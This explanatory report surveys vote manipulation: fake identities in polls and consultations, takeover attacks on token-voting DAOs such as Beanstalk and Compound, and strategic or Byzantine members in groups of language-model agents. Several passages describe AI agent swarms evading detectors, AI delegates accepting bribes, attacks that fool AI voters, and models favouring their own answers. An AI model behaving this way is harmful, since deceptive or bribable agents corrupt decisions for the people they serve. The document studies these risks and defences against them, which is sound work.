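With two options, A and B, the rule chooses an option if all the votes are for it and tosses a coin if both receive votes. If nobody else votes for B, a voter who prefers A needs only one vote for A to win. If the others have voted for both options, there will be a coin toss whatever this voter does. If the others have all voted for B, one vote for A forces a coin toss, and further votes add nothing. The rule is therefore false-name-proof, meaning that nobody gains by voting more than once, but it also tosses a coin when 100 people prefer A and one prefers B. According to Conitzer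 and Yokoo, no false-name-proof rule comes closer to majority voting.

False-name-proof rules do worse with more candidates. Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved that all such rules work in the same way if they treat all candidates alike and never give a voter a reason to stay away. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks a candidate at random. Otherwise, it draws two candidates at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that candidate wins. If not, a coin toss decides between them.

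In the nine-voter example used earlier to compare voting rules, the voters disagree about every pair, so each of the three candidates wins with probability 1/3. Even if every voter ranked the same candidate first, that candidate would win with probability at most 2/3, because the rule might not draw them. With ten candidates, the maximum would be 1/5.

### When each extra identity has a price

These results assume that extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, instead assume that each vote after the first costs an amount c, on a scale where winning is worth 1. If both options have votes, their rule elects the leading option with probability

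min(1, 1/2 + c × lead).

If each extra vote costs c = 0.15, an option that leads by one vote wins 65% of the time, one that leads by two wins 80% of the time, and one that leads by four always wins. An extra vote never raises an option's chance of winning by more than 0.15, so it is never worth more than it costs. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other false-name-proof rule that treats both options alike and gives nobody a reason to abstain is more favourable to the leader.

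Chance affects the outcome only if the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), where c is the price of an identity divided by the value of winning. As the electorate grows, leads that small become rare, and the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches one. This holds only if c stays the same.

Suppose 5,200 people support a proposal, 4,800 oppose it, and winning is worth $1,000 to one of the opponents. Under majority voting, this opponent needs 401 extra votes.

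| Price of an identity | Cost of 401 extra votes | Worth buying under majority voting? | Chance that the proposal wins under Wagman and Conitzer's rule, with no false votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2,005 | no | 100% |
| $1 | $401 | yes | 90% |
| 10 cents | $40.10 | yes | 54% |
| 1 cent | $4.01 | yes | 50.4% |

As identities get cheaper, majority voting becomes easy to buy, and the false-name-proof rule gets closer to a coin toss. A larger electorate offsets this only slowly. If voters choose at random, the typical lead is about the square root of their number, so the electorate must exceed roughly 1/(4c²) before most results are decided without a lottery, where c is the cost of an identity divided by the gain from winning. In the example, that means 250,000 voters at $1 per identity and 25 million at 10 cents. The organizers must also set c for the participant with the most at stake. If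 a company would gain $1 million from winning and an identity costs $1, an option must lead by 500,000 votes to win without a lottery.

Software reduces the effort of creating each additional identity, which matters more than the effort of setting up. Writing a program to register accounts may take days, but once it works, registering another thousand may take almost no effort.

Voters can also gain by splitting the cost of an extra vote. Suppose A and B have two votes each and an extra vote costs c = 0.15. If A's two supporters split that cost, each pays 0.075 and gains 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also prevents this, but votes affect its outcome much less. With c = 0.1, an option with twice as many votes as its rival wins only about 57% of the time, however many people vote.

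### Fake comments and signatures

Officials running a public consultation can weigh the arguments and ignore the totals, so it is not formally a vote, but campaigners clearly believe that the totals matter. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on repealing net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. A New York state investigation found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

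A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each. According to internal documents, it wanted to give the Commission's chairman cover for the repeal. Of the fake comments opposing repeal, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million. The Commission repealed the rules although slightly more of the fake comments opposed repeal than supported it, so the number on each side cannot alone explain the decision.

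Wagman and Conitzer's rule could not have made a count of these comments reliable. If winning was worth at least the $4.2 million that the industry group spent, and an identity cost 49 cents, a safe lead would have been at least 4.25 million votes, roughly the total number of genuine comments from both sides.

Many of the names belonged to real people. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* describes how marketing websites collected personal details by offering gift cards, product samples and an e-book of chicken recipes. Arbel reports that the firms reused such details and claimed these people had joined the campaign, and that one firm copied data from a breach. Many of these comments would have passed a check that the name matched the address.

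Some firms that produce fake comments also produce fake petition signatures. According to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*, three of the firms had worked on more than 100 other campaigns. The investigation concluded that this work had produced another million fake comments and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

Petitions often only need to reach a threshold, and opponents can't sign against them. On the British Parliament's website, a petition is guaranteed a government response at 10,000 signatures and is considered for debate at 100,000. At 49 cents per signature, reaching these thresholds would cost $4,900 and $49,000. Full Fact's *General election petition data doesn’t show it’s been signed with MPs’ names* (2024) explains that the site asks signers for their name, email address, country and, in Britain,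 postcode. The article rejects a claim that thousands of the 2.7 million signatures on one petition were in politicians' names. The claimants had misread a table of signatures by constituency. Parliament doesn't publish a list of signers, which protects their privacy but makes it hard for outsiders to check suspicions of fraud.

The British health department classified 90,835 of 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on tobacco and vaping as fraudulent, according to research from the universities of Edinburgh and Bath described in Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, support would have fallen to about 19%, assuming that everyone answered this question. The researchers could not establish who was behind the campaign of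 fraudulent responses.

In an unresolved case in Southern California, the board of the region's air-quality agency rejected fees on new gas heaters by 7 votes to 5 in June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. Most items before the board attract fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the company's founder denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that CiviClick offers AI tools to personalize messages.

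Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied: two confirmed their comments, and three knew nothing about them. Even if these five were typical, the sample is so small that the share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Government Technology quotes agency insiders who think the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and many people at the meeting objected to the cost.

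### What language models change

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*, British officials noticed that the vaping responses came in quick succession from a few internet addresses and used the same wording. All but two gave the same answer on disposable vapes. IBTimes UK attributes the responses to AI, but such repetition looks more like the output of a simple script than that of a language model.

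A language model could have written each response differently. According to Tech Policy Press, a Harvard student used GPT-2, a very early model, to submit close to 1,000 comments in 2019 to a consultation on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. But varied wording would not have hidden the internet addresses or the identical answers.

An attacker with enough identities can also vary the answers. If the 90,835 false responses had split 60–40 against the restrictions, they would have looked far more natural, and the full count would still have shown a narrow majority against. The attacker gives up some votes by doing this, but that matters little when more false votes are easy to produce.

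Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, expect attackers to use groups of agents that have thousands of distinct personas, coordinate in secret, join online communities, post at irregular times and test which messages work best. Such agents could escape many current detectors, which look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

This policy brief reports no experiment with such a swarm. It cites studies in which language models cheaply wrote convincing election falsehoods and shifted people's beliefs in the laboratory. But it also cites evidence that a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. The brief's claims that swarms will create an apparent consensus within days or erode trust in elections are forecasts.

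Evidence that false accounts persuade people is weak, but this is less reassuring for polls and consultations. A false account on social media has to change someone's mind to affect a vote, while the organizers of an open poll count a false account's vote directly. A platform for AI delegates has the same weakness if one person can register several delegates.

### Checking who takes part

The most direct defence is to ask for proof of identity. Conitzer and Yokoo expected that requiring something like a social security number would cause most online applications to fail, because people fear identity theft or prefer to stay anonymous. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes planners who suggest asking only for a postcode, or asking about the person's stake in the issue, such as whether they cycle regularly. A language model can answer such questions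 as easily as a resident can. Another suggestion is to verify people first and then let them comment anonymously, which requires them to trust whoever holds the records.

Strict identity checks can change the result by excluding genuine voters. Suppose 5,500 people support a proposal and 4,500 oppose it, but a quarter of the supporters and only 5% of the opponents lack the required document. The proposal then loses by 4,275 votes to 4,125, even though nobody cast a false vote.

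Organizers may not need to check every voter's identity. Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposes checking whether selected groups of votes came from different people and discarding some votes if they did not. He identifies when this removes the incentive to use false names. For example, if A has 100,000 votes and B has 300, the organizers can declare A the winner once they have confirmed that 301 of A's votes came from different people. In a close vote, they would have to check nearly half of all votes.

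Proof of personhood is meant to show that an account belongs to a distinct person, ideally without revealing which one. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger credentials but warn that millions of people lack formal identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Proof of personhood also cannot show who chose the vote, since a verified person may let a delegate decide or sell the use of the account. It limits how many votes each person has, which stops one programmer from casting millions but does not stop a campaign that rents accounts from thousands of people.

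Rate limits are less of a burden on participants. An organizer can cap the number of votes from one internet address, or require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Conitzer and Yokoo note that the cap has to be fairly high because many users may share an address, and that one person can solve several puzzles by hand. In Wagman and Conitzer's terms, a CAPTCHA raises c, but only while it is harder for programs than for people.

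The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that the state legislature passed a bill forbidding anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a public agency. Agencies would also not have to treat messages from bots as if people had sent them, so officials would not have to answer every automated request. But they would still have to recognize the bots, and mistakes would harm real people. Schroeder and colleagues also expect false accusations of being a bot to be used as a weapon against people.

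### Rules that tolerate some false votes

Organizers who cannot keep all false identities out can try to limit the damage. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method that uses the links between accounts on a social network. An attacker can easily create accounts and connect them to one another, but has more trouble getting real users to connect to them. The false accounts therefore form a cluster with few links to everyone else, and organizers can limit how many accounts they accept from it. Schroeder and colleagues predict agents that befriend real people, which would undermine this defence. Organizers might also mistake newcomers with few contacts for false accounts.

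Organizers can also require more than a simple majority. Suppose they are confident that at most 20% of votes are false, and they adopt a proposal only if it gets more than 60%. Even if every false vote is in favour, a proposal that passes has more than 40 of every 80 genuine votes, which is a majority. But if the false votes all oppose it, it needs more than 75% of the genuine votes to pass. If the false share reaches a third, the threshold has to be two-thirds, and the attacker can block any proposal by casting all the false votes against it. This rule is suitable only where wrongly keeping the status quo does less harm than wrongly changing it.

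*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* models each voter as having a random number of identities, with a distribution that measures such as CAPTCHAs can change. The organizers want the right option to win with high probability, and to be able to judge afterwards whether it did.

How fake votes are distributed can matter more than how many people cheat. In a vote between 5,200 supporters and 4,800 opponents, with both sides equally likely to cheat, the larger side still wins more than 99% of the time if a random 5% of people cast ten votes each. If only 1% cheat but cast 1,000 votes each, it wins about 67% of the time. A cap that lets people cast a few extra votes may therefore be good enough when cheating is spread evenly, but it protects much less when one side organizes the cheating.

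### Choosing participants by lot

Organizers can draw names at random from a population register and invite only those people to answer, instead of counting volunteers. Creating more accounts then has no effect, because the accounts are not on the register. A random sample of 1,000 people who all reply gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, whether the population is 100,000 or 10 million. The sample has to come from the register, because a random sample of the responses to the British vaping consultation would have been about 76% false.

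The main difficulty is getting people to reply. Only 3% of the people the Californian air agency contacted replied, and if people with strong opinions reply more often, the sample no longer represents the public. A register also leaves out some residents, and participants may let a chatbot answer for them.

Random selection also excludes nearly everyone who wants to be heard, including people who know the issue unusually well. California's open-meeting laws guarantee the public a right to comment, so an agency there could use a random sample to measure opinion but would still have to accept comments from everyone else.

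## Attacks on token-weighted voting in decentralized organizations

In most decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), members get one vote for each token they hold. Tokens are units on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. A member with 10,000 tokens has 10,000 votes whether the tokens are in one account or a hundred, so creating false identities, which can distort an online poll, adds no votes. But tokens are for sale, so an outsider can buy or borrow enough of them to win.

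Winning a vote can give an attacker control of a lot of money. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that DAO treasuries hold more than $30 billion in total. Most proposals are yes-or-no votes, so an attacker can vote for the outcome it wants. The computational hardness of manipulating weighted votes among three or more candidates therefore doesn't protect these proposals.

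### How a DAO decides

A DAO's rules are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. At Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, a decision goes through four stages:

1. A member submits a proposal, along with the code that would carry it out. According to Compound, this takes 25,000 votes, which can come from the member's own tokens or from holders who have delegated theirs.
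2. The proposal waits for two days. The contract then records how many votes each account has, and tokens bought later do not count.
3. Members vote for about three days, and everyone can see the running total. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and the votes for it reach a minimum, called the quorum.
4. The proposal waits again, in a contract called the timelock. Anyone can then trigger it, and the code runs automatically.

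*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Half of them vote on the blockchain, as Compound does. The other half vote on a website, where voting is free, and rely on a few trusted people to carry out the result. Those people can stop an attack by refusing to act, but they can also ignore a legitimate vote.

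### What a takeover costs

Suppose a DAO's tokens are worth $500 million in total, and holders of 4% of them vote against an attacker's proposal. The attacker needs slightly more than 4% of the tokens, which cost just over $20 million at the current price. If the quorum is 5%, the attacker needs $25 million worth of tokens. If the treasury holds $60 million and the proposal would give all of it to the attacker, the attack looks very profitable.

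The actual profit depends on what happens to the token's price. Buying so many tokens drives the price up, and a successful theft drives it down before the attacker can sell. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical case in which the attacker pays 25% more than the starting price for 4% of the tokens, and the price then falls to a fifth of its starting level.

| | Treasury holds $60 million in other assets | Treasury holds $10 million in other assets and $50 million in the DAO's own tokens |
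|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tokens | $25 million | $25 million |
| Resale of the tokens | $4 million | $4 million |
| Value of the stolen treasury | $60 million | $20 million |
| Result for the attacker | gain of $39 million | loss of $1 million |

Feichtinger and colleagues accordingly consider the treasury's value without the DAO's own tokens the best guide to how attractive it is to attackers.

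An attacker who borrows tokens avoids the loss on resale, because they return the tokens and the lender bears the fall in price. At 10% interest a year, borrowing $20 million of tokens for ten days costs about $55,000, although the attacker also has to put up collateral. An attacker can also limit the loss by selling early. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a November 2023 attack on Indexed Finance in which the attacker bought tokens, voted and sold them before voting closed. Members narrowly voted the proposal down. A second attacker bought more tokens a few days later and gave up only after negotiating a payment of about $10,000.

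### Turnout and concentration

Low turnout makes these attacks affordable. If holders of 8% of the tokens, instead of 4%, had opposed the attacker in the example, it would have needed twice as many tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues measured turnout in 26 DAOs in March 2024, using the last five votes in each. On average, holders of only 5% of all tokens voted.

Most of these DAOs count a token only if its holder has delegated it before the vote, either to someone else or to themselves. Delegates voted with only 34% of the tokens delegated to them. In three DAOs, a single delegate controlled more than half of the delegated votes. In six, at least one account held more tokens than had been delegated in total, so its owner could have gained a majority by self-delegating before the vote.

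Attackers may have trouble finding enough tokens to buy. On Uniswap, a large exchange that runs on smart contracts, the tokens for sale exceeded the usual number of votes in only two of the DAOs. This count excludes exchanges run by companies, where many more tokens may be available.

### Beanstalk, 2022

On 17 April 2022, an attacker took over Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to keep a stable value. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), an account by the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, reports that the attacker used a flash loan to steal about $77 million of users' assets. A borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral.

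Feichtinger and colleagues put the loan at about $1 billion. It gave the attacker a two-thirds majority, enough under Beanstalk's emergency procedure to carry out a proposal immediately. The proposal claimed to donate money to Ukraine. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, add that the proposal had been public for the required 24 hours, but members could not inspect the code it relied on because the attacker had not yet put it on the blockchain.

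Feichtinger and colleagues estimate the total damage at $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. The developers' figure leaves out Beanstalk's own tokens, which probably explains most of the difference. The developers shut down voting and paused the system after the theft. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the security firm Omniscia blamed a flaw in the voting system and claimed that the code in use differed from the code it had audited. The developers disputed Omniscia's account. If Beanstalk had recorded balances before voting started, as Compound does, the borrowed tokens would have been useless for this attack.

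### Compound, 2024

The dispute at Compound involved tokens that buyers had accumulated over several months. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a large holder known as Humpy, wanted Compound to invest some of its COMP tokens in the group's product, goldCOMP. Members rejected a request for 92,000 COMP in May 2024, according to ForkLog's *Compound Community Suspects Governance Attack*. A second proposal failed to reach quorum.

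Proposal 289 then asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, for one year. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reports that the proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Only 57 addresses voted, according to ForkLog. The Block puts the sum at 5% of Compound's treasury, while Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* puts it at a quarter.

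Pahari and colleagues traced the purchases to 29 addresses, which had received more than 560,000 COMP from company-run exchanges over the previous four months. The buyers borrowed another 118,000 COMP from Compound. This gave them over 680,000 tokens, while members discussing the proposal had estimated about 325,000. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, so opponents had little time to respond. Many opponents had probably stopped paying attention after the first two proposals failed, since fewer votes opposed each successive proposal.

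Pahari and colleagues call this an attack, although the purchases and late votes broke none of Compound's voting rules and the proposers did not hide what they wanted. Their proposal on the voting site Tally presents goldCOMP as a source of income for COMP holders. CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) reports that Humpy denied the group could steal the money. However, Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* cites estimates that the investment would have given Humpy enough COMP to influence later votes.

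The 680,000 tokens were worth about $33 million, at roughly $48 each, which was more than the proposal would have transferred. The plan could still make financial sense because the buyers kept their tokens. CoinDesk reports that the price fell 6.7%, which would have cost them about $1.8 million on the tokens they had bought.

The Golden Boys agreed to cancel the proposal. In return, Compound's side offered a new product for COMP holders that took Humpy's interests into account, according to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote*. Members later gave a designated party the power to veto proposals.

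### How common such attacks are

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents, and Pahari and colleagues classify 16 of them as governance attacks, meaning that a different governance mechanism would have prevented them. In ten of the 16, someone acquired tokens to win a vote, and five of those ten attempts failed. The other six exploited bugs in the voting contracts, which fits poorly with Pahari and colleagues' claim that governance attacks work even when the code has no bugs. The ten token acquisitions are therefore the better measure of the weakness in token voting itself.

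The remaining 12 incidents include bribery, deceptive proposals and faults in the financial services that the DAOs ran. For example, an attacker took over Tornado Cash's voting system in May 2023 with a proposal that closely resembled one the members had already approved. Its code let the attacker replace the proposal after the vote.

Pahari and colleagues found that seven of the 48 DAOs they studied, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, shared all three weaknesses that Compound had in 2024. Anyone could buy votes quickly, nothing prevented a surge of late votes, and nobody had the authority to stop a harmful proposal. The researchers selected the DAOs in May 2024, and some may have changed their rules since.

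### What AI agents could add

Blockchain records are public, so a program can monitor many DAOs to find those with large treasuries and low turnout. Researchers have already compared dozens of DAOs this way, and defenders can use the same data.

Software could also make it easier to test whether members are paying attention. In 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to Synthetify, a largely abandoned DAO. Nobody else voted on them, and a proposal that emptied the treasury then passed unopposed. A language model could easily write more convincing proposals for many DAOs at once, but the case studies by Feichtinger and colleagues and by Pahari and colleagues include no attack run by an AI agent.

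There is also little evidence of AI agents voting in real DAOs. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined descriptions of 750 projects and found ten that presented agents as participants in governance, including Governatooorr, an AI delegate from the company Autonolas. These descriptions show what developers offer or plan but do not document any votes. AI delegates may have voted without anyone noticing, because a blockchain address does not reveal whether a person or a program controls it.

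*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The voter used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now outdated, and tried to choose the option that would most help the organization grow. Its choice matched the actual result 92.5% of the time. But most votes were lopsided, and the winning side held 94% of the voting power on average. In the 156 closest votes, where the winner had at most 60%, the AI matched the result only 54.2% of the time.

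The AI's vote can match the actual result and still be a bad choice, because that result may be a successful takeover. Capponi and colleagues therefore checked whether the token's price rose after the decisions the AI supported. The price rose after 32–52% of those decisions, depending on the type of proposal, and after 46–48% of the decisions the DAOs actually made. This is weak evidence that the AI could recognize a harmful proposal.

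*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a DAO in which AI agents, each representing a group of stakeholders, score every proposal and make the final decision without human oversight. An attacker would then need to persuade the agents instead of buying tokens, and could try to do this through the proposal's text.

AI could also help attackers buy votes without buying tokens. Suppose someone in the $500 million DAO holds $100 of tokens and would lose $80 if the attack succeeded. If their votes have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, selling them costs the holder less than one cent on average. If holders of slightly more than 4% of the tokens sold their votes for 1% of the tokens' value, the attacker would pay about $200,000 instead of the roughly $20 million needed to buy the tokens.

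Token holders can already rent out their voting rights through Paladin Lending, but Feichtinger and colleagues found too few votes on offer there for an attacker to rely on that market alone. Researchers have also built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would keep vote buying secret, though Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in operation. More speculatively, AI agents could bargain with thousands of small holders for their votes, and an AI delegate told only to maximize its principal's income might accept a bribe.

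Security researchers have not yet studied these possibilities thoroughly. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) reviews 118 academic papers and finds only isolated work on AI agents as participants in blockchain governance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) names unstoppable autonomous agents as a possible danger but leaves open which threats are realistic.

### Delays and time-weighted votes

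Recording balances before voting starts stops flash-loan attacks but does little against someone who buys tokens earlier. The delay between the proposal and the recording also needs to be long enough for members to respond. Several of the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied wait for only one block, a batch of transactions added to the blockchain every few seconds. Holders who have not yet delegated their tokens have almost no time to do it.

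Wango and colleagues propose basing each account's votes on a weighted sum of its past balances. Suppose a DAO uses the average balance over the past 30 days, and an attacker buys tokens three days before the vote. Each token then counts as a tenth of a vote, so the attacker needs more than 40% of the supply to defeat long-standing holders of 4%. But an attacker who buys the tokens a month before the vote gets full votes. At Compound, where the buying took place over four months, a 30-day average would have discounted only the most recent purchases.

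Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, goes further by requiring members to lock up their tokens for up to four years. A longer lock gives a member more votes, but the number declines as the lock nears its end. An attacker therefore cannot sell right after the vote and has to bear the fall in price. Wango and colleagues report no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's voting system. However, the system gives newcomers little influence, and early members may keep a great deal of power even if their interests no longer match the organization's.

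Other rules deal with late votes. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal, and three other DAOs extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the quorum late. Pahari and colleagues think Compound's Proposal 289 would probably have failed under either rule. This is plausible because opponents needed fewer than 50,000 more votes, but they would still have had to notice the late surge of support and respond.

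### Vetoes and spending limits

A veto can stop an attacker who has already won the vote. At Venus, a majority of votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the veto holder cancelled it. According to Pahari and colleagues, someone had the power to block the proposal in each of the five failed token acquisitions. But a veto works only if its holder is paying attention. Yuan Finance had a veto, but its holder did not use it and the attack succeeded. A veto also gives a few people power over every decision, which DAOs were meant to avoid.

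A spending limit does not give anyone this power. If no proposal in the example could spend more than $5 million, the attacker would have to win five votes to recover the $21 million it lost on its tokens. Members would have several chances to notice and respond, but large projects would be harder to fund.

### Square-root voting and split identities

Some DAOs try to limit the power of large token holders. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger et al., 2026) describes two related methods. Under quadratic voting, casting v votes on a proposal uses v² units, so ten votes use 100. Under square-root voting, an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, so an account with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes.

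Under square-root voting, an attacker can again gain votes by using false identities. Splitting tokens equally among k accounts multiplies their votes by √k, so 100 accounts have ten times as many votes as one. Suppose the DAO has 500 million tokens worth $1 each, and 200 honest members with 100,000 tokens each oppose the attacker. These members together hold 4% of the supply and have about 63,000 votes.

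| Accounts the attacker uses | Tokens needed to match the opposition | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 billion, eight times the supply | impossible |
| 200 | 20 million | $20 million |
| 10,000 | 400,000 | $400,000 |

Square-root voting makes a takeover by a single attacker impossible if each person has only one account, but if accounts are free, it makes the attack 50 times cheaper than under ordinary token voting. It is therefore safe only with reliable proof that each account belongs to a different person. The DAO Optimism has one chamber that votes by tokens and another that gives each verified citizen one vote.

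### AI as a defence

AI tools can check a proposal's code for security problems before the vote, and *Web3 x AI Agents* describes systems designed to do this. A tool that compared the code with the proposal's description might have caught the trick at Tornado Cash. But according to Allen and colleagues, AI methods for finding faulty or fraudulent smart contracts work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data, and an attacker can keep revising a proposal until it passes the check. Screening the code would not have helped at Compound, where members objected to the proposal's stated purpose. An agent that alerted members or the holder of a veto to unusual token purchases and late votes would have been more useful there.

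AI delegates could also make takeovers more expensive by voting with tokens that now go unused. If they raised the opposition in the $500 million DAO from 4% of the tokens to 40%, an attacker would need more than $200 million worth of tokens to outvote it. But if most of the delegates used the same model, an attacker could instead look for a proposal that this model would wrongly support, and might need very few tokens of its own.

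## Strategic members in groups of language-model agents

Developers often give one task to several language models and let them vote on the answer. These agents usually share the goal of finding the right answer, so the vote is meant to cancel out individual mistakes. It does this less well if some agents are working toward a different result or if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why models vote and debate

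A model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and different models can fail on different questions. In a vote, several agents answer independently and the most common answer wins. In a debate, they read one another's answers and arguments, revise their own, and vote after a few rounds. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) describes a "council" in which four models each answer a clinical case and rank all four anonymous answers. One model, the chair, then writes the final answer.

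Most of the benefit of debate among agents seems to come from voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared the two methods on seven benchmarks, mainly with small models, and a majority vote without discussion usually did about as well as a debate. The task also matters. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) found in *Voting or Consensus?* that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus procedures improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

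### Mistaken, strategic and Byzantine members

A mistaken member wants the right answer but gets it wrong. A strategic member follows the rules but pursues its own goal, as an agent run by a supplier might when a group chooses which product to buy. A Byzantine member may do anything, including lying, sending contradictory messages or deliberately voting for wrong answers. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, also count unreliable but well-meaning agents as Byzantine, because the other members cannot tell them from malicious ones.

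Suppose nine agents vote between answers A and B. Seven are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The table shows how the other two affect the result.

| The other two members | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| are also right 70% of the time | 90% |
| guess at random | 84% |
| always vote for A, when A is right | 97% |
| always vote for A, when B is right | 65% |
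| always vote for the wrong answer | 65% |

Two members who always back A do as much damage as saboteurs when B is right, but they help when A is right. If each answer is right half the time, the group is right 81% of the time, and most of its mistakes are choosing A when B is right. A user who knows about this bias can trust a narrow majority for A less. Byzantine members need not have such a predictable bias.

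A strategic member can also influence the other members by exaggerating its confidence or giving misleading arguments.

### Shared mistakes

The 90% figure holds only if the agents make mistakes independently. If 20% of questions mislead every agent, and each agent is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, each is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of nine is right only about 80% of the time, and adding more agents cannot raise this above 80%.

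Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this problem with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and even a very large panel with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models had made their errors independently and 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

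Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the same problem appears on legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

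Voting works better when wrong answers are scattered. If four of nine agents give the right answer and the other five each make a different mistake, the right answer still has the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that this can happen in open-ended reasoning, where there are many ways to go wrong. Multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option lack this advantage.

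Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. Replacing weak members with better ones may therefore make the group's errors more correlated.

### Votes for one's own answer

Models also tend to favour their own work. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answer difficult science questions and then vote for one of the four written answers. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81% of the time when the answers were anonymous and 88% when they were labelled with the models' names.

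Much of this may be sincere, since a model should vote for its own answer if it judges that answer correct, and GPT-5 was right 85% of the time working alone. The increase after the names appeared is better evidence of bias, because a name does not indicate the quality of a particular answer. Showing the names also raised the share of votes without a majority from 14% to 23%, and GPT-5's answer won 41% of the time instead of 30%.

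Models may also favour answers from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models scored replies to customer complaints, and each gave its own family the largest advantage. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other three. If four models on a panel of nine come from the same family and vote for one another's answers, they need only one more vote for a majority, even without agreeing on a plan.

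An organizer can hide which model wrote each answer and ignore each model's ranking of its own answer, one of the methods compared in *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025). This does not remove favouritism towards related models, and under the Borda count a strategic model can still rank its strongest rival lower than it honestly would.

### The one-third bound

Computer scientists studied groups with hostile members long before language models existed. They call such members "Byzantine", a term from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the main result, which is that a procedure can guarantee agreement among the honest members of a group of N, of whom B are Byzantine, if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Fewer than a third of the members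 may therefore be Byzantine, so a group of four can tolerate one and a group of seven can tolerate two.

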